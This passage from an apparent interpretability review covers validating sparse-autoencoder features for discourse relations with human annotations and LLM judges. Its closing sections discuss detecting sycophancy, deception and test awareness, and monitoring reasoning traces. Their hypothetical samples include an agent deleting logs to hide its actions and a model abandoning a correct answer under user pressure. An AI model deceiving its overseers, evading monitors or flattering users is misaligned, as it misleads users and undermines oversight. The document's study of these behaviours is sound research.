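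Discarding connective detectors first would save effort. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took the top 100 candidate "reasoning" features in each of several settings and inserted the tokens that activated them most into text that involved no reasoning. Depending on the setting, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active. Similarly, a candidate feature for cause that responds to "because" in a list of unrelated words may be detecting the word rather than the causal relation. It might also respond to implicit causes, so a high activation on the list is a reason to test the feature further before discarding it.

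*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* patches in both directions for word relations, adding the relevant SAE features to neutral inputs and removing them from inputs that have the relation. Both directions are worth running for discourse relations too, and the researcher should measure the change in the model's own answer rather than in a probe's. Repeating the patches with unrelated but equally active features would show how often any disturbance of that size changes the answer. If no single feature has an effect, patching the whole activation at the same token would show whether the information is there. If that has no effect either, the model may store the relation at a different token or work it out only when it processes the question.

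Passages written for an experiment differ from ordinary text, so a feature that passes tests on them should also be tested on real implicit relations from PDTB, where annotators have recorded a connective that fits each relation. The researcher could show the model each passage without that connective and have it choose among several connectives, with and without the feature suppressed. If the model uses the feature for cause, suppressing it should make the model less likely to choose "because" where the annotators did, but leave its choice of "for example" in other passages mostly unchanged.

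## Circularity when language models interpret features

Both intervention studies on discourse relied on text written by language models. Language models also write most published descriptions of features and often grade them. If language models describe a feature, write the test text and grade the description, a mistake they share can go unnoticed at every stage.

### How automated interpretation works

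In automated interpretation, a researcher runs the subject model, whose features need describing, over a large corpus. The researcher collects passages where a feature is strongly active and highlights the active tokens. A second model, the explainer, describes what the highlighted tokens have in common. A judge model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity in new passages, and the description's score depends on how often those predictions are correct. The same model can be both explainer and judge.

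Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe three versions of the judge's task in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. Suppose the description is "concession" and the passage is the one about the cancelled trial, which ends "However, the company expects approval."

- **Simulation:** the judge predicts the feature's strength on every token, perhaps 8 out of 10 on "However" and 0 on "company". This takes a capable model and a lot of computing.
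- **Detection:** the judge decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage.
- **Fuzzing:** the researcher highlights some tokens, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the feature.

Detection and fuzzing take less compute, but both have drawbacks for discourse. Detection can give a high score to a description that is right about the type of text but wrong about the feature. Fuzzing depends on where in the passage the feature fires, and a judge can't tell from the description "concession" whether to expect activity on "However" or on the final period.

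Passage length matters too. Researchers often show the explainer only about 32 tokens of context, and two newspaper sentences can easily be longer than that. The explainer may then see "However" and the text after it, but not the statement that the second sentence contrasts with, so it has to guess the relation from the connective.

Scoring a description by how well a judge model can use it to predict a feature's activations isn't completely circular, because the activations come from the SAE and not from the judge. A description unrelated to the feature will score poorly. But the explainer and the judge can both misinterpret a word in the same way. Suppose a feature fires on 50 of 100 passages, exactly those that contain "but". The explainer labels it "concession". The judge also associates "but" with concession, so it predicts activity on the same 50 passages and gets a perfect score. If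 trained annotators would mark only 20 of the 50 as concessions, the feature's precision as a concession detector is 40%. Human labels reveal the mistake because annotators identify concessions independently of both models.

### A description that mentions discourse markers

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues looked for features in Llama 3.2 1B that respond mainly to one language (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, 2025). Their feature 67343 in the last layer responds to English. GPT-4.1 read the 40 passages that activated this feature most strongly and described "a wide variety of conversational and narrative fragments", including idioms, filler words, discourse markers (words like "well" and "so" that organize talk), and references to people, places and actions. The description also mentions pronouns, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs, hesitations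 and question-and-answer formats.

A judge then scored the description on 100 examples for each test, half of them active:

| Test | Accuracy | Active examples accepted | Inactive examples accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.72 | 37 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Fuzzing | 0.57 | 19 of 50 | 12 of 50 |

The feature fires on nearly every English passage in the corpus, including all 1,000 from one of its three sources. The scoring passages came from 15 languages, so almost all the inactive ones must have been in other languages. The judge could do fairly well by accepting passages that looked like English conversation, whether or not they contained a discourse marker. The detection score, which is well above 0.5 and typical of automatic descriptions, might therefore falsely reassure someone who finds this description while searching for discourse features. In a purely English corpus, there would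 be hardly any inactive passages to test the description on.

Fuzzing is harder here because the judge has to say which words activate the feature. A judge guessing at random would score 57% or more about one time in ten, so there is little evidence that the description identifies those words.

Andrylie and colleagues contrast this feature with feature 5889, whose description is about formal or factual writing and has a detection accuracy of 0.70. They conclude that the two features distinguish styles of English. But feature 5889 also fires on nearly every English passage, and its published examples include hesitant speech full of "uh" and "um". A simple check would be to score each description on the other feature. If the scores barely changed, neither description would be specific to its feature. Deleting "discourse markers" from the first description and scoring it again would show whether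 that phrase contributes anything.

A narrow description can score worse than a vague one. GPT-4.1 described a Korean feature as marking terms related to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. In the detection test, the judge accepted 2 of the 50 active passages and none of the inactive ones, for an accuracy of 0.52. The description fitted some of the strongest passages, but the feature fires on almost all Korean text. Across the features that Andrylie and colleagues studied, precision averaged 0.85 and recall 0.64. They attribute this difference to writing descriptions from the strongest passages but also testing them on weaker ones.

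The choice of test passages and the judge's instructions can change scores even more. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) describe the "experts" in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. They retested an earlier method by Herbst and colleagues, who had reported an F1 above 0.8 for most experts, and found an average F1 of 0.38 on one model and 0.31 on another. The original test used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 0.67. In the new test, only 15% of the examples were positive, so such a judge would have scored 0.26. The new test also instructed the judge to reject mere word overlap. A published score for a "concession" feature therefore means little without the score that a judge accepting everything would get on the same test.

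### How well model judges agree with people

If model judges make the same decisions as people, researchers can use them where human judgements would cost too much. Three recent studies have measured this agreement.

Paulo and Belrose avoided descriptions. They showed a judge five short passages, four of which activated a feature, and asked which was the intruder. The human judges were the researchers themselves, and the main model judge was Claude Sonnet 3.5. On 56 features from a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, against 20% expected by chance. This rose to 78% when the active passages came from the strongest tenth of the feature's activations. Features that were easy for people were mostly easy for the model too, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

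Lasy and colleagues had two people and a language model decide whether each of 150 passages fitted a description of an expert. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents explain the parts of small transformers, then had people and models rate the explanations.

| Study | What the judges decided | People with people | People with models |
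|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | which passage is the intruder | correlation 0.87 | correlation 0.85 |
| Lasy and colleagues | whether a passage fits a description | 81%, kappa 0.49 | 86%, kappa 0.60 |
| Khan and colleagues | how good the description of a component is | kappa 0.83 | kappa 0.76 |
| Khan and colleagues | whether the description of the whole task is right | kappa 0.96 | kappa 0.80 |

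The models come close to human performance in the first three rows and fall further behind in the last. The samples are small. The human correlation in the first row comes from 40 features with three to five sets of passages each. Lasy and colleagues found no significant difference between their two kappas.

The other argument for model judges is that they save money and time. Andrylie and colleagues spent about $50 describing and scoring 540 features, with 200 judgements per feature. At ten seconds per judgement, a person would need 300 hours to make the same judgements. The SAEs for that one small model contain about two million features, which would take about 1.1 million hours to judge by hand. People aren't perfectly consistent either, as the kappa of 0.49 shows.

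The intruder results can also be used to look for biases that models share with each other but not with people. Across the 56 features, the four larger models' scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with each other and 0.81 with people's. Shared biases could contribute to this gap, but noise could explain most of it. People saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature, compared with 100 for the models, so their scores are noisier. Suppose the features' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.25 and people saw 15 sets for each. Even if everyone agreed perfectly about which features were easy, the correlation would be about 0.97 between two models and 0.91 between a model and a person.

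None of these studies included a task of identifying discourse relations, so they provide limited evidence about features for concession. A feature that fires on every "but" would do very well in the intruder test because both people and models would quickly detect the word. Their agreement that the feature is coherent would not show whether it represents concession. The closest evidence for linguistic categories comes from the LinguaLens study, in which linguists agreed with almost all of GPT-4o's choices of features, but they too were judging activation patterns on model-written sentences. Researchers who want to use a model to judge discourse relations should measure its agreement with trained discourse annotators separately for each relation.

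### Memorised findings and unreliable reference answers

Another way to evaluate an automatic explainer is to check whether it reproduces human experts' published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with six circuit analyses. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, designed its own experiments and described what each component of a circuit did. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to those in the original papers. The agent appeared competitive with the human analyses, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description in a single pass.

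Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues had also used. Claude listed the circuit's components and their roles from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

The agent's work had given little sign of this. Claude hadn't said that it recognized the task, most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms, and its results weren't perfect. A researcher who looked only for copied wording would probably have missed the problem.

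Models can also guess well without remembering anything. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude proposed a procedure close to the published one without running an experiment. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 circuits. It described the overall task correctly 77% of the time, the same as their own agent, which had to test its hypotheses. But Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the task from examples without loading the model. Discourse features are easy to guess this way because there are few common relations to choose from. An explainer that sees several passages with "however" will probably suggest contrast or concession, whatever the feature does.

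To find out how much their agent relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance barely changed until the weight of the shuffled results exceeded 0.7, then fell substantially. So memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. At lower noise levels, the agent might have been relying on memory or still finding the pattern in the noisy results.

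A similar test would work for feature descriptions. The researcher would give the explainer the usual passages but move the highlights to random tokens, or replace most of the passages with ones that activate other features. If the explainer still wrote "concession", it wouldn't be basing the description on the feature's activity.

The published accounts were sometimes doubtful themselves. One paper had labelled a component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. In 150 passages of ordinary text, the component gave that token the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that gave a different but reasonable label would lose points. Annotated corpora have the same problem, but double annotation at least shows how often a second trained annotator chooses a different label.

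Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert account. They swap the weights of two attention heads and measure how much the model's output changes, which should be little if the heads do the same job. The experts' groupings of heads did better on this measure than random groupings in all five tasks reported, and the agent's groupings usually fell in between. A test like this can show that two components are interchangeable but not what to call them. Two features that both detect "but" would pass even if the explainer had described both as "concession".

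To avoid memorised and doubtful answers, Khan and colleagues left out the familiar name-completion circuit and used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. Each program specifies what the model's components should do, so the correct answer doesn't depend on an expert's interpretation. No one can write such a program for concession in natural text, so human annotation is the nearest equivalent.

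### Have models memorised annotated corpora?

There is direct evidence that language models have memorised at least one annotated corpus. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) describes asking ChatGPT for the first examples in the training data of CoNLL-2003, a news corpus in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organizations. ChatGPT reproduced the opening sentences word by word, with each word's part of speech, phrase label and name label. Two coding models, GitHub Copilot and WizardCoder, could also reproduce the first lines. The paper notes that people have uploaded the corpus to GitHub several times, and that all three models had trained on GitHub data.

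This shows that a model can memorise labels as well as text. It doesn't show how much of the corpus the models have memorised, since the opening lines of a file may be what people copy most. Nor does it show that models have memorised discourse treebanks, which differ in availability and format. GUM is free to download, and its discourse files contain both text and labels, so it is probably more exposed to memorisation than a licensed corpus. PDTB stores its labels in separate files that refer to the articles by character position. A model that had memorised a line from one of those files would still have to work out which words the line described.

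A model's training data may also include the articles but not the labels. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the report on GPT-3, checked whether overlap between test sets and training data had inflated the model's scores. In some datasets with apparently high overlap, the shared text didn't reveal the answers. One test of predicting the last word of a passage had substantial genuine overlap, but the model's score on the examples without overlap was within 0.5% of its score on the full test. An explainer trained on a Wall Street Journal article therefore hasn't necessarily learned how PDTB annotators labelled it.

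Prompting a model to continue an annotation file is a simple first test for memorisation. If the model reproduces a long stretch of labels exactly, it has memorised them. If it fails, it may still have memorised labels that a different prompt would elicit.

Disagreements between annotators allow a more sensitive test for memorisation. Suppose two equally qualified people labelled the same documents separately, and only the first person's labels were published. The researcher takes 200 relations that the two labelled differently and where the model's label matches one of theirs. A model that hasn't seen the published labels should match each person about 100 times. If it matched the published annotator 130 times, that would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number and strong evidence of memorisation. The comparison has to use the first annotator's original labels, because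 corrected labels may be more accurate, and the model could match them more often for that reason alone.

The researcher could also edit a passage so that its relation changes. For example, if PDTB labels a sentence as the reason for the one before it, the researcher could rewrite that sentence as an unexpected consequence and ask people to confirm the new relation. If the model still outputs the old label, it has probably memorized the passage. The researcher could also compare accuracy on old and newly annotated documents, but the documents should be similar in genre because, as we saw, relation classifiers do much worse on unfamiliar genres even without memorization.

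### How circularity survives human annotation

Without human annotation, language models can both write the feature descriptions and judge them. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe a feature directly from its direction in activation space. Models had written the training descriptions, which came from Neuronpedia, and another model had filtered them for quality. A model also evaluated the trained model's descriptions by comparing them with other Neuronpedia descriptions. The best version matched the Neuronpedia description for 56% of 1,000 randomly chosen features that had passed a strict quality filter.

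Meng and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement doesn't show that the descriptions are correct. If the reference descriptions focus too much on single words, as Wu and colleagues found for automatic descriptions, the trained model will learn to do the same and score well for it.

Comparing a feature's activity directly with gold labels removes the model judge from this chain. But language models and the researcher's choices can still affect the result in several ways.

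**The explainer was trained on the treebank.** Labels that the explainer has memorised can't change where the subject model's feature fires, so they can't inflate a direct comparison between the feature's activations and the gold labels on new documents. But a researcher might show the explainer passages from PDTB and take the answer "concession" as independent support for the annotators' category, when the explainer was only recalling their labels. A researcher might also measure a model judge's accuracy on PDTB at 90% and then trust it on new text, where it is much less accurate. The tests for memorisation can detect both problems. Newly annotated documents prevent them, as long as people wrote the text and no model in the study has trained on it.

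When a language model writes the test sentences, it tends to produce clear, typical examples. Its concessions may nearly always contain "but" or "although", which makes a feature that only detects connectives look like a concession feature. The sentence pairs in LinguaLens and the alternative endings in *Discursive Circuits* both carry this risk. To check for it, the researcher can use a simple word list to classify both the generated sentences and an annotated corpus. If the list does much better on the generated sentences, they are too easy. The researcher can then use passages from a corpus instead, or keep only the generated ones that several annotators label the same way.

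Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a small comparison in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, where they used SAE features with automatic descriptions to find differences between sets of documents. They tested this on film descriptions with existing genre labels and on answers that a model had written in different tones. GPT-5 rated how well the top features matched the known differences, and the average was 0.75 for the films and 0.80 for the tones. The model-written texts didn't score much higher, but a bias in GPT-5's ratings could have raised both scores.

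**People correct a model's draft.** GDTB's annotators started from a software-generated draft and changed little of it. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 relations, of which 100 are true concessions. The draft labels 70 of these correctly and misses the other 30. It also mislabels 30 contrasts signaled by "but" as concessions. If people correct half of each kind of mistake, the relations labeled as concessions will include 85 true concessions and 15 contrasts.

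Measured against the corrected labels, a feature that fires on exactly the true concessions has an F1 of 0.85. A feature that fires wherever the draft labels mark a concession also has an F1 of 0.85, although its F1 against the true labels is only 0.70. Because the correction was incomplete, a perfect feature gets the same score as one that reproduces the draft's mistakes.

The 30 relations that people changed distinguish the two features, because the perfect feature is right on all of them and the copy is wrong on all of them. A researcher with access to the draft should therefore report a separate score for the changed relations. A feature that resembles the draft will always do badly there, so this score is useful only alongside the others. Having new annotators label a sample from scratch also helps. If they agree with the draft much less often than the correctors did, the draft probably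 influenced the correctors. Labels that people produce without a draft avoid the problem but cost more.

**Choosing and testing a feature on the same labels inflates the best feature's score**, even if the labels are perfect. Automated interpretation can introduce the same problem less obviously. An agent that rewrites a description until its score stops improving is fitting the description to the test passages. A researcher who tries several judges or prompts and reports the best result is also fitting to those passages. Held-out documents solve both problems, provided the researcher fixes the feature, description, judge and prompt in advance and uses the documents only once.

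The hardest problem to notice is a bias that the judge and the subject model share. Both have learned from large amounts of similar text, and both may treat "but" as a sign of concession more often than trained annotators do. Suppose a judge reads passages where a feature fires and classifies 58% of them as concessions. To correct for its mistakes, the researcher can use its error rates on passages that people have labelled:

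$$\text{true share} = \frac{r - f}{t - f}$$

Here $r$ is the share of the feature's firings that the judge accepts, $t$ is the share of true concessions it accepts, and $f$ is the share of other passages it accepts. If $t$ is 0.80 and $f$ is 0.10 in ordinary text, the true share is $0.48/0.70$, or about 69%.

The feature activates mostly on "but", which is also where the judge makes most of its mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepts 40% of the other passages that activate the feature, the true share is only $0.18/0.40$, or 45%. Using the judge's error rates in ordinary text would have greatly overestimated this share.

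People therefore need to label a random sample of the feature's firings. With 200 labels, they can estimate its precision to within about seven percentage points. These labels may make the judge unnecessary for a single feature, but a judge is still useful when there are thousands. In that case, people should check samples from different kinds of features, including those that fire on common connectives.

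Using several judges only partly helps. Khan and colleagues used two models from different companies and kept the lower of their scores, partly because models can favour their own writing. This guards against one judge scoring too high, but not against a mistake that both judges make. Passages that separate the relation from its usual cues, such as one with a "but" that annotators did not label as a concession, are more likely to reveal such a mistake.

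### A protocol for testing a discourse feature

The order of the steps matters because each one prevents information from a later stage from influencing an earlier one.

1. **State the claim.** Write down the relation, the annotation scheme and its version, and where in the passage the feature should fire. "Fires at the end of the second argument of a contrast or concession, as PDTB 3 defines them" is specific enough to test. "Tracks discourse" isn't. Say also whether the claim is that the feature overlaps with the relation, represents it, or affects the model's output.

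2. **Obtain the test labels.** Choose documents that people wrote and that none of the models has trained on. Recent transcripts of speech are a good choice because much new text on the web may come from language models. At least two trained annotators should label the documents separately and without a draft. If their kappa for the relation is low, use a broader category or choose another relation. GDTB's corrected test set is a reasonable substitute when new annotation is too expensive, but a researcher who uses it should test for memorised labels and report that its annotators worked from a draft.

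3. **Choose the feature on other documents.** Use a separate annotated set to select the feature, layer, token position and threshold. The explainer can write its description at this stage. Give it passages long enough to contain both arguments, and repeat the request with the highlights moved to random tokens. Then fix every choice, including the baselines.

4. **Score the feature against the human labels.** Run the subject model on the test documents and compare the feature's firings with the annotations. No other language model should take part in this step. Score the baselines described earlier in the same way.

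5. **Separate the relation from its cues.** Run the earlier tests on implicit relations and ambiguous connectives. If the feature succeeds only when a connective is present, change the description to say so.

6. **Have people read the errors.** Mix the feature's false alarms and misses with some correct cases, and give them to annotators who don't know which passages activated the feature. If they suggest a better description, test it on further documents, since these have now influenced it.

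7. **Add a model judge only if the study needs more data.** Check it against people on a sample of the feature's own firings and on passages where the feature is silent. Report its error rates for the relation in question, along with the score that a judge would get by accepting everything.

8. **Intervene on the feature.** Use the patching methods described earlier, on passages whose relations people have labelled. If changing the feature has no greater effect than changing equally active but unrelated ones, describe it as a feature that tracks the relation, and don't claim that the model uses it.

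## What the annotations can and cannot validate for alignment

If a feature passes every step of this protocol, a description such as "contrast or concession" is justified. But alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, mostly want to know whether a model flatters its users, deceives them, or behaves better when it recognizes a test. How much discourse annotations can help depends on what an annotator would have to know to label each of these behaviors.

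### What a reader can judge from the text

In the sentence "The company said that the trial had succeeded," readers can see that the writer attributes the claim to the company, but not whether the company believed it. The company may have lied, knowing the trial had failed, or made an honest mistake by misreading its own data. Training the annotators better wouldn't help, because the wording is the same in both cases.

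The same distinction applies to the concepts that matter for alignment:

| Concept | What a labeller has to know | Is the text enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | who the text presents as the source of a claim | yes |
| Concession | whether one part denies an expectation that another part raises | yes |
| Stated purpose | what goal the text gives for an action | yes |
| Hedging and expressed commitment | how certain the wording is | yes |
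| Sycophancy | the user's view, and what the model answers without it | no |
| Deception | whether the model represents its own statement as false, and what the statement is for | no |
| Awareness of being tested | whether the model distinguishes tests from real use | only if the model writes it down |

Annotators rely on background knowledge as well as the text when they label discourse relations. They need it, for example, to see that a cancelled trial makes approval unlikely. Other readers share that knowledge, so a second annotator can check the label, but nobody can check a label for deception by rereading the sentence.

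Several concepts in the upper half of the table are easy to confuse with something outside the text, such as the writer's actual motive or confidence. Suppose an AI agent writes "I am deleting the logs to free up space." RST has a purpose relation, and annotators would agree that the stated purpose is to free up space. A feature validated against purpose annotations should fire on this sentence whether the agent needed the space or wanted to hide what it had done. Likewise, a hedging feature responds to "probably", which a model can write about something it would get right every time.

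Evidence about deception has to come from experiments on the model. A researcher could put a fact in the prompt, confirm that the model reports it correctly when nothing is at stake, and then give the model a reason to deny it. If the model then answers falsely, that is evidence of deception however the answer is worded, though the researcher would still have to rule out that the model was playing a role or had misread the prompt.

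Annotations can only partly show whether a model is aware of being tested. Annotators can mark a sentence like "This looks like a test", but a model can write that and behave no differently, or adjust its behaviour without writing anything. To look for unstated awareness, a researcher could change a detail that suggests a test, such as an obviously invented company name, and see whether the model acts differently on the same task.

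### Concession and giving way

A feature that passes all the tests for discourse concession has not been shown to detect sycophancy, even if it often fires when a chat model abandons a correct answer because the user objected. "Concession" looks more useful for alignment than it is because, in everyday use, it means giving way in an argument, and a sycophantic model gives way to its users.

Imagine that a model has correctly answered that 51 is not prime, and the user replies that it certainly is. The model could answer in any of these ways:

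| Reply | Discourse concession | Gives way to the user |
|---|---|---|
| "You're right, 51 is prime." | no | yes |
| "Although I said otherwise before, 51 is prime." | yes | yes |
| "It does look prime, but it's 3 × 17." | yes | no |
| "No, it's 3 × 17." | no | no |

A response can contain or lack a discourse concession whether or not the model gives in, so annotating one property doesn't establish the other. The most natural way to hold one's ground politely is to grant a point and then disagree, which is a discourse concession, while giving in bluntly involves none. A feature that accurately tracks discourse concessions might therefore fire more often when the model resists.

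The choice of comparison can hide this. In an invented example, the feature fires on 70% of the replies in which the model gave way, 85% of those in which the user objected and the model stood firm, and 20% of replies to ordinary questions. The feature is responding to disagreement, but a researcher who left out the replies in which the model stood firm could mistake it for a sycophancy detector.

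Giving way to the user isn't always sycophantic either. If the model had first said that 51 was prime and the user had corrected it, "You're right" would be the right reply. To measure sycophancy, the researcher needs to know what the model answers when the user expresses no view, which an annotator can't tell from a single reply. Suppose the model answers "not prime" in 96 of 100 samples without the user's opinion and in 41 of 100 with it. The opinion lowered the rate of correct answers by 55 percentage points, on a question the model could evidently answer. If the model had answered correctly in only 55 of 100 samples without the opinion, deferring to a confident user might have been reasonable.

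It's well established that chat models sometimes drop correct answers under pressure from users, but no published study appears to have tested whether a feature validated against annotated concession contributes to this. The closest result is the effect that Jing and colleagues found for politeness features, but a model can be polite without conceding.

To make the connection, a researcher would need conversations that vary the user's view and whether the user is right, while keeping the question the same. The feature would have to distinguish unjustified changes of answer from justified ones. To show that the model uses the feature, the researcher would then suppress it and check that the model gives in to mistaken users less often. They would also need to check that the model still accepts valid corrections, because a model that ignored all users would pass the first check.

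### Annotated reasoning traces

Before they answer, reasoning models write out their steps in a long reasoning trace. Traces are the discourse closest to alignment work, since developers monitor them for signs that a model is doing something wrong. They also differ from the newspaper articles in RST-DT and PDTB. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that well-organized prose rarely shows the author checking a calculation or abandoning an approach, so the older schemes have no good labels for these steps.

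Their scheme cuts a trace into steps, usually sentences, and splits a sentence if its parts have different functions. "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes a reasoning step followed by a planning step. The scheme has eight types of step, including planning, reasoning, assumption and reflection, and 14 types of link between steps. For instance, a "verify" link runs from a result to the plan to check it, and a "backtrack" link runs from an abandoned plan to its replacement. Links always point forwards, and a step can have several, so the steps form a graph, as in SDRT.

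Another group of schemes comes from education research. In the 1980s, Alan Schoenfeld recorded students thinking aloud as they worked on mathematics problems and divided the recordings into episodes such as reading, planning and verifying. For *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained annotators to apply seven episode labels to DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 38 school mathematics problems. The follow-up, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), added a label for giving the final answer and covered 15 models.

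| Scheme | Human-labelled material | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningFlow, step types | 31 traces, about 2,100 steps | people with people | alpha 0.89 |
| ReasoningFlow, links | the same traces | people with people | alpha 0.92 |
| Seven episodes | 3,087 sentences | GPT-4.1 with people | kappa 0.76 |
| Eight episodes | 7,067 sentences | GPT-5 with people | kappa 0.83 |

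Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The ReasoningFlow values are higher than GDTB's 0.77 for relation senses, although the annotators worked separately and compared their labels only afterwards. The values may be higher partly because the four annotators also wrote the paper, and because one of them had already cut the traces into steps, so they couldn't disagree about boundaries. But reasoning traces probably are easier to label than news, because they more often use phrases like "Let me check that" to state what a step is doing.

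The bottom two rows show how well a model reproduces human labels, not how often two people agree. The kinds of errors matter as well as the overall agreement. In Li and colleagues' confusion matrix, people labelled 20.3% of the test sentences as verification and GPT-4.1 labelled 28.4%. GPT-4.1 found 91% of the human-labelled verification sentences, but only 65% of the sentences it labelled as verification had the same human label. A study that relied on GPT-4.1 would overestimate how often DeepSeek-R1 checks its work by 40%.

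Lee and colleagues also used models to extend their labels to 1,260 traces. Their best automatic system for links had an F1 of 0.65 against the original human annotations. On 30 other traces, the researchers corrected the system's output, and its F1 against the corrected version was 0.87. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the traces differ, but we'd expect a higher score if people left some of the system's mistakes uncorrected. The 31 traces that people annotated from scratch are the better choice for validating features.

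Validating features on any of these traces would require a word-list baseline even more than validating them on news would. In the follow-up study, verification sentences were full of words like "wrong", exploration sentences of words like "maybe" and "suspect", and progress-monitoring sentences of words like "confusing" and "messy". The researchers take this as a sign that the labels pick out real differences in behaviour, but it also means that a feature for the word "maybe" would look like a feature for exploration.

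Annotators can only label what a developer lets them see. In the same study, exploration made up 9.2% of DeepSeek-R1's output, including its trace, and 0.7% of the visible output of OpenAI's o1-mini. Because o1-mini's trace is hidden, we can't infer that it rarely explores.

### Features and directions for reasoning steps

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), by Venhoff and colleagues, extracted directions in the activation space of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models that correspond to backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing an example. On 50 new tasks, adding a direction made the corresponding behaviour more common, and subtracting the direction made the behaviour less common. These directions are candidates for the same kind of validation as SAE features, although they are not SAE features themselves.

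Others have looked for SAE features, usually by comparing feature activity on reasoning traces with activity on other text and keeping the features that differ most. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports that Galichin and colleagues began with a vocabulary associated with reasoning and kept features that fire selectively on those words. This approach is almost certain to find features related to those words, but it doesn't show whether the features represent anything more.

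The same paper gives a mathematical reason why SAEs might learn the word and miss the behaviour. Suppose that when a model backtracks, its activation contains one component for the word "wait", which is always much the same, and another for everything else about backtracking, which varies with the problem. If both have a total strength of 1 but the second is spread over 100 directions, its typical strength in each direction is 0.1.

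The sparsity penalty in the SAE objective, with weight $\alpha$, lowers every strength by $\alpha/2$ and removes any that would fall below zero. This is exact when the directions are at right angles. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the "wait" component shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Of the other 100 strengths, about 95 disappear, and those left have only around 1% of the 100's original total squared strength. The SAE therefore has a clear feature for "wait" and almost nothing for the rest, even though its dictionary contains all the right directions. The calculation leaves out how SAEs learn their dictionaries, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how often it does.

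Concession could have the same problem. The word "but" hardly varies, while one statement can defeat the expectations raised by another in many different ways.

The paper's experiments fit this account. The paper counts a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it is active on reasoning, inactive on other text that merely contains phrases from reasoning, and stable when the reasoning is reworded. The token-insertion test described earlier eliminated many candidates. For the rest, a language model searched for unrelated text that would activate the feature and for paraphrases that would deactivate it. No feature passed in any of the 22 settings. The test is very strict because a thorough search can find exceptions to almost any feature, including one that is right 95% of the time on ordinary text. Such strictness makes more sense for a feature meant to monitor a model that might be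 trying to avoid detection than for one meant to describe typical text.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) provides contrasting evidence. It reports extracting a backtracking direction from a base model, which had not yet been trained to reason. Adding this direction to the activations of the version trained to reason made that version backtrack. The direction did not favour words like "wait" when projected onto the model's vocabulary, which suggests that it does not cause backtracking simply by making those words more likely. Directions from later layers did favour such words but were worse at producing backtracking.

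These results are compatible because projecting a direction onto the vocabulary tests whether it directly promotes a word in the output, while inserting tokens tests whether a feature responds to a word in the input. A direction that doesn't directly promote "wait" could still activate on every "wait" in the input. The two papers also studied different things, since a direction computed from examples of backtracking isn't subject to a sparsity penalty.

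Human-labelled traces could help show whether a feature represents backtracking or just fires on the word "wait". "But wait, hold on" is a standard example of the monitoring label in the episode scheme, but a solver who writes it may or may not then abandon the approach. ReasoningFlow's backtrack links record whether the plan changed. A researcher could collect sentences with "wait" that precede a change of plan, sentences with "wait" that don't, and changes of plan without any such word. A feature that fires on the first and third groups but not the second is much more likely to represent backtracking than one that fires on "wait". Only 31 traces have links that people drew unaided, so the researcher would probably have to annotate more.

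### What a step says and whether it mattered

Even a feature that matched the "checking" annotations perfectly would only identify passages where the model writes that it is checking. For such a passage to count as a check for safety purposes, we'd want the model's answer to depend on it.

Lee and colleagues give the best available evidence on how far annotated links between reasoning steps can differ from the model's computation. They compared the annotated links in QwQ-32B's solutions to competition mathematics problems with a causal measure called Thought Anchors, which hides one step from the model and measures how much the token probabilities in a later step change. If the links matched the computation, hiding a step should mostly affect the steps annotated as depending on it. The causal scores predicted the links better than chance, but no better than a rule that links each step to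 the ones immediately before it.

The researchers conclude that the causal dependencies don't reflect the discourse structure. Some of the mismatch may come from measurement error. A model annotated the discourse links, and its F1 against human links was only 0.65. Hiding a step can also miss a real dependency. If the model being tested works out in step 3 that x is 17 and repeats it in step 9, it can still read the value from step 9 when step 3 is hidden. Still, these results don't justify assuming that an annotated link between two steps marks a causal one.

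This affects how to read another of their findings. A language model judged whether each reasoning step was correct, and the researchers followed the links from the incorrect ones. Of these, 14.4% led to a wrong final answer, 6.0% led to a correct one, and 79.6% didn't connect to the final answer. They describe the last group as unused, which here means that the annotation has no path from the error to the answer. An abandoned calculation could still influence what the model does next, for example by making it avoid a method.

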